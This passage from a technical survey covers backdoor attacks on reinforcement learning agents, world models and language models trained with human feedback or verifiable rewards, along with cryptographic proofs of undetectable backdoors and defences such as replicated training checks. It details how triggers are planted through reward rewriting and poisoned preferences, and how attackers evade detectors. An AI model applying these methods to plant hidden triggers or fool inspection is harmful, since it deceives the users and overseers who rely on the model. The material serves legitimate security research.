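V(s) = average of (1[a = target] − γV(s′) + γV(s′)) = π(s, target)

1[a = target] equals 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, so its average is the probability that the agent takes the target action. The value of a triggered state therefore cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if the agent always takes the target action.

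If c = 1 in the first counterexample, Survive is worth 10. The action that leads to Survive now earns a reward of −9 followed by a future worth 9, for a total of 0. The target action earns 1.

A second correction protects ordinary behaviour. On the step before a trigger, the attacker subtracts the discounted value of the triggered state from the reward and adds the discounted value of the same state without the trigger. The agent then gains nothing by heading for places where triggers appear, so it has no reason to take the detour in the second counterexample.

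Both corrections need an estimate of future rewards, which is hard to obtain while an episode is still running. TrojDRL alters rewards during play, one step at a time. SleeperNets waits until the episode is over and adds up the discounted rewards that actually followed each step. The attacker then picks a random share of the steps, inserts the trigger into the recorded observations, rewrites the rewards and lets the learning algorithm train on the altered record. The agent never encounters the trigger during play, only in its records. In practice, the altered reward is

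±c − α · γ · V̂(s′)

where V̂ is the estimate, c sets the size of the bonus and penalty, and α determines how much of the future the attacker cancels.

### What the theorems guarantee

Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about the altered environment. The first is that a policy is optimal in triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there. The second is that a policy is optimal in ordinary states if and only if it is also optimal in the original environment. A learning algorithm that finds an optimal policy will therefore learn the backdoor without performing any worse in ordinary states.

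The proofs assume that triggered states never occur naturally and that the trigger maps different states to different triggered states, so it could in principle be undone. They also assume that the attacker knows the exact value of every state under the agent's current policy. A real attacker can only estimate these values from finished episodes. Deep reinforcement learning also does not always find the best policy, and the altered rewards change whenever the policy does, while standard convergence proofs assume fixed rewards. The theorems therefore describe the policy that successful training would produce, and only experiments can show whether training succeeds.

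### Results in six environments

Rathbun and colleagues compared the three attacks on agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. Highway Merge and Car Racing are driving tasks, Safety Car is a simulated robot that navigates by distance sensors, and Trade BTC uses historical Bitcoin prices. The return in the table is the backdoored agent's total reward without the trigger, as a percentage of an ordinary agent's total reward, capped at 100%.

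| Environment | Poisoning rate | Attack success, SleeperNets | Attack success, TrojDRL | Attack success, BadRL | Return, SleeperNets | Return, TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% | 99.0% | 91.4% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% | 97.0% | 26.6% |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% | 96.5% | 81.3% |
| Trade BTC | 0.005% | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% | 100% | 100% |
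| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 100% | 97.7% |
| Q*bert | 0.03% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% | 100% | 100% |

The poisoning rates are upper limits, because the attacker stopped altering steps whenever the success rate reached 100%. The actual rate for SleeperNets fell to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in Trade BTC. The paper's introduction cites rates below 0.05%, but the limit was 0.5% in three of the environments.

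On the Atari games, TrojDRL's attack success rate was already close to 100%. The attacks differed most where a single wrong action can be disastrous. In Highway Merge, the target action was to merge right, which can cause an immediate crash. BadRL almost never succeeded there because it selected so few states to poison that the agent hardly ever encountered the trigger.

The comparison somewhat favours SleeperNets, because Rathbun and colleagues restricted the other two attacks to give all three attackers similar powers. They ran TrojDRL without its ability to overwrite actions, and BadRL with a handmade trigger instead of an optimised one. A dishonest trainer would not face these limits.

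Cancelling the future, the central idea of the theory, was also unnecessary in four of the six environments, where SleeperNets still reached a success rate of about 100% with that term switched off (α = 0). The term raised the success rate from 22.3% to 100% in Car Racing, and from 83.5% to 99.3% in Highway Merge with a small bonus. With a bonus of 40, SleeperNets reached 100% in Highway Merge without the term, while TrojDRL reached 57.2% with the same bonus and poisoning rate. Much of SleeperNets' advantage therefore seems to come from altering finished episodes and correcting the reward before each trigger.

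The attacker still had to choose the poisoning rate carefully. In Highway Merge, SleeperNets succeeded 1.1% of the time at a rate of 0.1% and 95.1% of the time at 0.25%. At 5%, the agent's ordinary return fell to 77.4%, even though the second theorem holds for any rate below 100%.

SleeperNets leaves the choice of trigger open, and later work has focused on that choice. *TooBadRL* (2025) optimises when the trigger appears, which parts of the observation it changes and by how much, and reports success rates above 97% in several control tasks. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) applies its attack to a real TurtleBot3 robot. The attacker can change the camera image with a printed pattern but cannot control the robot's other sensor readings, so the attack learns triggers that work under this restriction.

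### Rewards that give the attack away

Because SleeperNets cancels out future rewards, its altered rewards can become very large in magnitude. In the first counterexample, it has to assign a reward of −9 in an environment where ordinary rewards never exceed 1, and this magnitude grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledged that a victim who scans for outliers could notice these rewards.

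*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) reports that SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards from −5 to +6 in Q*bert, where ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1. A one-line check for rewards outside the permitted range would catch both attacks without false alarms. Many training programs also routinely clip rewards to a fixed range, which weakens the attacks even if nobody is looking for them.

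If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the bonus in the first counterexample is at most 1, while the other action leads to future rewards worth 9. TrojDRL's stronger attacker forces the agent to take the target action more often, but this doesn't help because the action's consequences stay the same.

Adversarial Inception changes the recorded consequences by rewriting the recorded actions. The attacker searches a finished episode for steps where the agent did something good, inserts the trigger into the observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. In the edited record, the agent sees the trigger, takes the target action and does well. In the example, the target action appears to earn 1 plus the future worth 9, for a total of 10, which is more than the true action's 9. Rathbun and colleagues prove the same two guarantees as for SleeperNets while keeping rewards within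 the environment's limits, but the proof assumes that the attacker knows the best action in every state.

The practical version, Q-Incept, estimates this with a separate network that learns the value of each action from the agent's records. It is more likely to poison steps that turned out unusually well or badly. On the good ones, it replaces the agent's action with the target action and sets the reward to the highest seen so far. On the bad ones, it keeps the agent's action and sets the reward to the lowest seen so far, so that ignoring the trigger appears to lead to a low reward.

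The next table shows attack success when all three attacks had to respect the limits. In CAGE-2, the agent defends a computer network.

| Environment | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
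| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Without the rewritten actions, Q-Incept's success rate in CAGE-2 never exceeded 5%, so those actions account for most of its success there. Highway Merge remained difficult to attack even at a poisoning rate of 10%. Its rewards are always positive, so the attacker cannot punish the agent for ignoring the trigger, and a crash ends the episode immediately.

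Q-Incept also defeated state sanitisation, a defence that cleans a deployed agent's observations. The defence learns from clean observations how they normally vary and removes whatever does not fit. It cut the attack's success rate to 18% while the agent still played well, but it left a large mark where the trigger had been. When the attacker ran the same procedure in advance and trained the agent to react to this mark, no setting of the defence both stopped the attack and kept the agent useful.

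How much reward size matters depends on the attacker. SleeperNets and Q-Incept both assume an intruder on the victim's own training system, where the victim may inspect the records. A dishonest trainer who delivers only the finished agent can set any reward and switch off the clipping, and may not need to alter rewards. BackdooRL, an earlier attack that Rathbun and colleagues describe in "SleeperNets", used full control of training to make an agent imitate a second, harmful policy whenever it saw the trigger.

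### Backdoors through human preferences

Developers also use reinforcement learning to make language models helpful and harmless. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This training doesn't necessarily remove an existing backdoor. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that backdoors its researchers had planted in language models could survive standard safety training.

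In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied whether one of the people comparing responses could plant a backdoor. Their attacker writes harmful prompts that end in a secret word and marks the more harmful response as better. The attacker wants a model that refuses harmful requests unless they contain the word. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by adding the word to part of a public Anthropic dataset and swapping the preferences. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

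The reward model was easy to corrupt. Its accuracy is the share of response pairs in which it scores the harmless response higher. Guessing would give 50%, and a lower accuracy means it scores the harmful one higher more often than not. The table gives the results for the smaller model.

| Poisoned share of preference data | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
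| none | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5%, was enough to reverse the reward model's preferences, and the change did not show in its ordinary accuracy. But the language model acquired the backdoor only when about 5% of the data was poisoned, at both model sizes. Poisoning 3% was enough if the language model went through the prompts twice, but the backdoor was weaker. It was also enough if the attacker poisoned only prompts about one topic, but the backdoor then worked poorly on other topics.

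The second stage is harder because the language model now writes the responses instead of the attacker. The reward model can reinforce a harmful response only after the language model has produced it. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the method tolerates false preferences because honest annotators often disagree. They think a share of 5% is probably impractical for a real attacker. Even this result assumes that nobody checks the annotations and that the developer reuses the same prompts in both stages.

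These percentages do not limit a dishonest trainer, who has far more control than an annotator. During reinforcement learning, the trainer can assign rewards to triggered prompts directly and include as many of these prompts as necessary.

Reinforcement learning made the backdoor more general. When Rando and Tramèr used the same poisoned data for supervised training alone, the secret word did not work on unfamiliar prompts and topics.

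### Rewards from automatic checks

Newer models also learn from problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, and this training doesn't use the reward model that Rando and Tramèr attacked. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker can still plant a backdoor by contributing only prompts, without tampering with the checking program. Each prompt combines a checkable problem with a harmful request, so that a model that refuses the request also loses the reward for the problem. About 200 of these prompts were enough, whatever the size of the rest of the training set.

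With the trigger, the share of harmful responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 9.0% to 75.7%, while its math performance improved about as much as with clean training. The trigger is a long instruction, and its wording causes part of this kind of increase. In one test on a Qwen model without a backdoor, adding the trigger raised the rate of harmful responses from 2% to 18%, compared with 59% when the model had the backdoor.

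Guo and colleagues also planted backdoors with 200 examples of supervised training and compared the results on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last two rows show how often each attack still succeeded after a defence against backdoors in language models.

| Attack success | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Requests like those in training | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Other kinds of harmful task | 38.9% | 81.9% |
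| After CleanGen | 28.5% | 57.0% |
| After CROW | 23.5% | 61.0% |

Supervised training produced the stronger backdoor on familiar requests, but the backdoor from reinforcement learning was harder to remove and generalised better, as in Rando and Tramèr's study. Guo and colleagues think that supervised training teaches the model particular pairs of prompts and responses, while rewards strengthen a range of behaviour that the model already produced occasionally. In their tests, four defences lowered the attack's success rate by only about 10% on average.

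Longer reasoning did not protect the model either. On a small reasoning model, the attack succeeded 83% of the time when the reasoning was short and 87% when it was long. Guo and colleagues concede that the trigger, a long instruction, is easier to detect than the single-word triggers that work in supervised training.

### A backdoor in the model of the world

An attacker can also influence an agent without tampering with its rewards or its training. Some agents learn inside a world model, a network that turns each observation into a latent state and predicts how this state changes after each possible action. The agent practises on these predictions instead of in the real environment. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) consider a victim who downloads a world model, chooses their own rewards and trains their own agent on clean data. As with BadEncoder, the attacker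 controls only the model that others build on.

The attacker trains the world model to map every triggered observation to a single latent state, the anchor. From the anchor, the target action leads back to the anchor, while every other action leads to a state that is hard to leave and leads only to poor outcomes. An agent trained in this model learns to take the target action at the anchor, even though it has never seen the trigger. The attacker doesn't know the victim's rewards, so the bad state presumably has to be one that would earn little reward in most tasks.

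A simulated two-legged walker trained this way scored 961 points without the trigger, about the same as with a clean world model. With the trigger, it scored 42, and the attacker controlled all six joints. When the victim trained the walker to run instead, the trigger still cut the score from 445 to 40, but only four joints followed the attacker's target. The attack was easier to notice on a four-legged robot with twelve joints, because the backdoored world model lowered the robot's score without the trigger from 697 to 519.

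Riaño and colleagues designed a second version for controllers that search the world model's predictions for a good plan at every step instead of learning a policy. This version steered the controller towards the target action in all four environments they tried. A detector could recognise the trigger while the system was running, but it could not provide an alternative action. Moderate fine-tuning on clean data did not remove the triggered failure, and fine-tuning strong enough to remove it also substantially damaged ordinary control.

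## Undetectable backdoors: what cryptography proves about a dishonest trainer

WaNet passed all the tests its designers ran and later failed against pruning. Any attack judged only by the defences it has survived can fail in the same way. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor that no efficient test would detect, even one that nobody has invented yet. They used methods from cryptography, where a typical proof shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable.

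### The detection game

In their definition, the attacker replaces the honest training algorithm with another one that returns a model and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can take any input and change it slightly so that the model's output flips. (Their classifiers have only two labels.)

Undetectability is defined by a game. A tester receives one model, which comes from either the honest algorithm or the dishonest one, and has to say which. The tester's advantage is

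| Pr(answers "backdoored" for a backdoored model) − Pr(answers "backdoored" for an honest model) |

A detector that flags 60% of backdoored models and 10% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.5, and one that guesses has an advantage of 0. The backdoor is undetectable if every detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. Cryptographers usually want the advantage to be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse power of n, the problem's size.

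Black-box undetectability guarantees that testers who can only submit inputs and read the outputs cannot detect the backdoor. White-box undetectability extends this guarantee to testers who can also see every weight.

Undetectability also depends on the tester's computing power. Computational undetectability holds only against efficient testers, whose running time grows no faster than some power of n, and it relies on an unproved assumption that some problem is hard. Statistical undetectability holds even against testers with unlimited computing power, because the honest and dishonest algorithms produce almost the same distribution of models. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest advantage any tester could have.

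### A backdoor that checks a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple black-box construction. The attacker divides the input values into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits, one for each group. An extra circuit in the network checks whether the number of non-negative values in each group is odd or even and compares the result with that group's secret bit. If all n groups match, the circuit overrides the network's ordinary output. With n = 20, an ordinary input matches by chance about once in a million, while the attacker can make any input match by changing the sign of at most 20 values. One more value determines which output the circuit gives.

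Anyone who reads the network, or collects enough triggered inputs, can work out this secret. The full construction therefore uses a digital signature. A signer has a private key for signing messages and publishes a second key with which anyone can check the signatures, but nobody can efficiently forge one without the private key. The backdoored model h̃ treats its input as a message w, a bit y and a signature σ:

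h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference between the backdoored model h̃ and the original model h. The construction works for any model and any training procedure, assuming only that one-way functions (which are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. Seeing triggered inputs also doesn't help anyone make new ones, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

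A tester who sees the weights still cannot find an input on which the two models differ, but may recognise the circuit that checks signatures. Gu and colleagues had ruled out a separate trigger detector in BadNets because a tester might notice it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature schemes need only four layers and would fit inside a deep network, but they do not prove that the circuit would be hidden there.

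They also prove that an attacker can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes its weights. Fine-tuning then cannot remove the backdoor, but it also cannot improve the network, which should make a user suspicious.

### Honest training on dishonest random numbers

Their white-box construction applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer of a network with one hidden layer. The classifier is

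h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution and the shifts bᵢ at random, leaves them fixed, and learns the weights wᵢ from the data. The dishonest trainer runs the same algorithm on the same data but draws the random numbers from a specially designed distribution. Adding the secret key to any input then moves every cosine by almost exactly half a period. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every feature changes sign. If two features contributed +0.8 and −0.3, they now contribute −0.8 and +0.3, so their sum goes from +0.5 to −0.5 and the label flips.

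To detect the backdoor, a tester who sees all the weights would have to notice that the random vectors share a hidden regularity along an unknown direction. The proof relates this task to Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Post-quantum cryptography relies on the same kind of assumption, that lattice problems like this one are hard. If the assumption holds, no efficient method, including spectral signatures, can detect the backdoor.

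A similar construction works for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The attacker draws the weight vectors from a normal distribution with covariance I + θνν^T instead of I, so they vary slightly more along a secret direction ν that has few non-zero entries. Detecting such a direction is the sparse PCA problem, which is assumed to be hard because it is assumed to be hard to find a planted clique, a group of points in a random graph that someone has connected to one another.

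These results cover only networks with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights stays random. The Fourier backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the two and obtain the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that even someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The attacker therefore gains little by planting the backdoor, although it remains undetectable.

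The construction also means that anyone who checks the training run instead of the model needs to check the trainer's random numbers as well as the data and the algorithm.

### Hidden collisions in deep networks

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a backdoor in a deep network can be statistically undetectable, even to a tester who sees all the weights. The secret is a vector z whose entries are each +1 or −1, and the network gives almost the same output for x and x + z for any input x. Normally, two inputs that differ in every value would give noticeably different outputs. The attacker can make two inputs produce nearly the same output but cannot force a chosen label, so this backdoor does not meet the condition f(T(x)) = c(y). It could still let someone alter an image without a matching system registering the change. An honest trainer could use the same secret to prove that a model is theirs.

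The theorem requires three things of the network:

- Its first layer multiplies the n input values by a matrix A of normally distributed random numbers, which reduces them to a much smaller number m and stays fixed during training.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

To plant the backdoor, the trainer chooses z, then draws each row of A from the normal distribution on the condition that the row's product with z is almost zero, and does the rest of the training honestly. Since Az ≈ 0, A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax, and the later layers cannot amplify the small difference.

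The resulting matrix is not exactly normal, because the procedure is more likely to produce matrices for which many vectors like z exist. The main part of the proof shows that the number of such vectors hardly varies from one matrix to another when m is much smaller than n. The total variation distance is then about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This step needs no hardness assumption, but Bogdanov and colleagues use one, again about lattices, to prove that nobody without z can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

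A simple test, adding up the squared entries of A, comes close to the maximum advantage of about √(m/n). Fixing each row's product with z removes nearly all of the row's variation along z, so the sum averages about mn − m instead of mn. With m = 100 and n = 10,000, the honest average is 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,414, and the backdoored average is 100 lower. This gives a tester an advantage of only about 0.03 on one model. But if a tester averaged the sums from 800 models by the same trainer, the shortfall would be two standard deviations.

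The experiments do not test the theorem where its guarantee is strong. Bogdanov and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network that turns small pictures of clothes into feature vectors, with m = 256 and n = 784. At these sizes √(m/n) is 0.57, so the bound guarantees very little, and they left the exact distance for future work. In a separate test on a single layer with n = 100 and m = 10, the planted vector made the length of Az about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms reached 0.03. This backdoor is stronger than the theorem allows, and a tester with unlimited computing power could detect it. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient testers still could not, but they have no proof.

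### Backdoors in pretrained classifiers

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, adapt the sparse PCA construction to image classifiers that have already been trained, and their trigger does force a target label. They change only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, where every output depends on every input. In some columns of these layers, they replace the weights w with

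w + η + ξ · s

where η is random noise, s is a secret direction with few non-zero entries and ξ is a random number. The trigger is a pattern that changes each pixel by at most 24 of 255 brightness levels. It pushes the image's features along s, each altered layer passes the push on to the next, and the last layer turns it into a higher score for the target label.

The theorem shows that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient tester can distinguish w + η + ξ · s from w + η with an advantage that stays above zero as the layers become wider. The honest model in this game is therefore the original classifier with noise added, not the original. Choudhary and colleagues justify this choice by proving that, under certain conditions, the noise changes almost no predictions. The noisy model is then as harmless as the original, so they argue that a sound detector must accept it.

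*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that training would not naturally produce such a noisy model. This limits the theorem's practical significance, because the theorem does not rule out a test that recognises the noise. A user with a copy of the original weights could compare the two sets of weights. Such a test would also reject harmless noisy models, but that matters little if honest publishers do not add noise.

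Choudhary and colleagues tested three detectors on ten pairs of models for each combination of network and dataset. The average advantage was 0.12, although the UNICORN detector reached 0.50 in two of the nine combinations. Clean accuracy alone would often have been a better detector. The last column of the table gives attack success after 20 passes of fine-tuning on a small set of clean images. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers.

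| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, noise only | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Attack success | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
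| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN, vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| Traffic signs, small convolutional network | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

With ResNet-18, a tester who knew what accuracy to expect could pick out most of the backdoored models just by running clean images through them. The theorem describes what happens as the layers grow without limit, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it does show that the theorem guarantees little at the sizes tested. The vision transformers are more convincing because their accuracy hardly changed.

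In "Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space", the attacker trains a classifier with an additional linear layer and finds the direction in the latent representation that best separates two classes. The attacker then stretches the layer's weights along that direction, without adding noise, and merges the layer into the output layer, so the finished network has the usual design. Because the direction is not random, a tester can estimate it, and the sparse PCA proof does not apply. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that no practical test can distinguish the stretching from the structure that training normally produces. It also assumes that the tester cannot train clean models for comparison, an assumption Goldwasser and colleagues did not need.

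In a ResNet18 trained on pictures of blood cells, the trigger made the network misclassify 96% of one type of cell as another, compared with 19% in a clean network. In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, it made the network misclassify 95% of cars as trucks, but the rate in the clean network was already 91%, so the backdoor added almost nothing. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 cases tested. The paper reports that no defence neutralised the attack without ruining the model, but limiting the size of the weights cut one success rate from 88% to 35%.

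Kalavasis and colleagues achieve white-box undetectability for a broader class of networks using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its workings stay hidden. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this construction is far from practical, and that even the honest models used for comparison must contain scrambled circuits.

### What the proofs mean for detectors

If the hardness assumptions hold, no efficient detector can find every backdoor in every kind of model. A model that passes all existing scanners may still have a backdoor, and better scanners will not eliminate this possibility. The same applies to certificates of robustness, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that a backdoored model can be indistinguishable from one trained to have no adversarial examples, even though every input to the backdoored model has an adversarial example.

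The proofs of undetectability do not cover the attacks researchers test on benchmarks, such as WaNet, BppAttack and Grond. A detector that catches these attacks is useful because real attackers may well use them.

Nobody has proved that a backdoor in an ordinary deep network can be undetectable when the network is compared with honestly trained ones of the same kind. The main obstacle is that nobody can describe mathematically how the weights of such networks are distributed. Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the first layer random, and Choudhary and colleagues avoid it by adding noise with a known distribution.

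The game also covers only the model. It does not cover the case where a user records the inputs that arrive later and finds that some have been altered.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, instead proves a limit on the attacker. Suppose the rule that decides which inputs are triggers enters training only through the labels of the examples. If training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches the model this rule, then the training procedure is itself a way to learn the rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run it to recover the rule. Training therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn.

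This limit holds even when the attacker runs the training, as long as nothing else in the training depends on the rule. The constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues avoid it because they use the random numbers or the weights. Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, both attacker and defender succeeded. When recovering the rule required solving a cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

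The result gives a victim limited help, because victims rarely have a representative set of triggered inputs. It also applies only to reconstructing the trigger rule, not to detecting or removing the backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a user could remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, comparing this to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The method comes from an older idea for correcting faulty programs.

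Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 1,000 but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 700 and 500, the user picks a random number, say 450, and has the program compute 700 + 450, which is 150 modulo 1,000, and 500 − 450, which is 50. The user then has it compute 150 + 50 and gets 200, the correct answer. With three calls, the chance of an error is at most 45%. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error much less likely. The user never learns whether the program would have added 700 and 500 correctly.

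The same approach works for a model if the true labels have a suitable structure. For example, when they are close to a linear function of the input, the user can work out the label of one input from the model's outputs on other, randomly chosen inputs. Those inputs look like typical data, so an attacker cannot corrupt the outputs on many of them without lowering the model's accuracy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that this method can correct the output for one input at a time when the labels are close to a linear or polynomial function. For a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees, they can clean the entire model. The user needs to query the model but does not need its weights.

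The cleaned answers are essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, and they are accurate on average. But the guarantee holds only if the true labels have a particular structure, and nobody has shown that the labels of photographs do. Whether a picture contains a cat, for example, is not a linear function of its pixels. The method therefore does not yet protect the image classifiers used in most backdoor research.

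Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had analysed a simpler remedy, averaging the model's output over many noisy copies of the input. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the original and the triggered input get nearly the same output. But the user has to guess how large the change might be, and more noise makes the model less accurate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that an attacker who cares about one particular input can corrupt the model's answers for everything near it, so averaging also returns a wrong answer.

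*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, 2024) studies when defence is possible. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe its setting as a game in which the attacker chooses the task, including the correct labels, but the input the defender must answer correctly is picked at random. The defender sees the weights but no correctly labelled examples. Christiano and colleagues prove that defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others. Kaneko notes that the impossible cases arise because the attacker chooses the function directly, which a data poisoner cannot do.

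*Oblivious Defense* reverses these roles, so the task is given and the attacker chooses the input. This is closer to the position of a dishonest trainer whose customer wants a traffic-sign classifier. The trainer cannot change what a stop sign is, but can choose which stop sign the network should misclassify.

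## Replicated training: checking the trainer instead of the model

A client who pays a cloud company to train a network knows what data and procedure the company was supposed to use. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) uses this knowledge in a test called RTTD (Replicate Training To Detect). The client has several companies run the same piece of training and looks for results that don't match the others.

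The researchers also showed that a dishonest trainer can get a backdoored model past inspection with a small change to training. They planted BadNets backdoors, which Neural Cleanse was designed to find, but lowered the learning rate (the size of the training steps) for triggered images only. When that rate was a hundredth of the normal one, Neural Cleanse missed half of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models. The weaker training makes the target label stand out less from the others. It probably also makes the trigger less reliable, and the researchers counted any attack success above chance as a working backdoor.

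### How RTTD compares providers

One provider, the primary, does the whole training run. The client divides the run into sub-runs of k steps and downloads the weights after each one. For some randomly chosen sub-runs, the client also sends the starting weights, data and settings to the other n − 1 providers.

Even honest providers return different weights. They shuffle the data differently, crop and flip images at random, and use hardware that rounds numbers differently. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so small differences can grow. Short sub-runs limit this growth. With one step per sub-run (k = 1), only rounding differences would remain, but the client would have to transfer the model after every step, and some providers may refuse such short jobs. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 2,000 steps per sub-run, about five passes through the data, which divided a full run into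 45 sub-runs. A dishonest provider can secretly train for more or fewer steps than agreed, but it has to teach the network a second task, and this should push its weights further from those of the honest providers.

Comparing weights directly is a poor way to measure this, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. RTTD therefore uses Zest, a distance based on behaviour. The client takes a set of reference images, divides each into segments, hides some segments at random and records how the network labels the altered copies. For each reference image, the client then fits a small linear model to estimate how much each segment contributes to each class. The weights of all these linear models form the network's signature, and Zest measures the angle between two signatures.

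Suppose there are 16 providers and the client assumes that at least 8 are honest. The 16 models give 120 pairwise distances, of which at least 28 are between honest models. The client sorts all 120 and takes the 28 consecutive distances with the smallest variance as the honest group. An honest primary provider's model should be about equally far from those of at least seven other honest providers, so the client checks whether seven of its 15 distances fit this group. The client does this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of numbers. It flags the provider if a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

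### What RTTD caught

In the main experiments, eight honest providers used separate machines and different random seeds. Eight malicious providers each planted a different backdoor: three versions of BadNets, two of the Wasserstein backdoor, and one each of WaNet, BppAttack and Adap-Blend. Over 15 experiments with different datasets and settings, RTTD judged 239 of 240 providers correctly, or 99.6%. It caught all 120 malicious providers and wrongly flagged one honest provider early in training. The paper's abstract describes the 99.6% as the share of malicious providers identified, but that share was 100%.

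The honest models also formed a tight group when the researchers continued training a VGG-19 network on ImageNet. That test left out BppAttack because its code ran out of memory. On a text classifier, RTTD judged all five providers correctly. Zest works only for classifiers, so encoders, game-playing agents and text generators would need a different distance measure. The tests did not include Grond.

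Models with a Wasserstein backdoor stayed equally far from clean models even when the trigger worked no better than chance. RTTD therefore seems to detect a departure from the agreed training, whether or not the backdoor works. This should help against new attacks, but it also means that RTTD detects departures only in the sub-run it checks. When a provider honestly trained a model that already contained a backdoor, RTTD cleared the provider. A backdoor planted during an unchecked sub-run can therefore go undetected in every later check.

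Jia and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method. Lowering the learning rate let the attacker evade a weight-based distance, but not Zest. To evade Zest, the attacker trained a clean model and penalised the backdoored model for labelling partly hidden images differently from the clean one. This reduced the distance, but never to that between two honestly trained models, even when the attacker knew the exact reference images. These attackers used only BadNets and the Wasserstein backdoor, so a better-designed attack might succeed.

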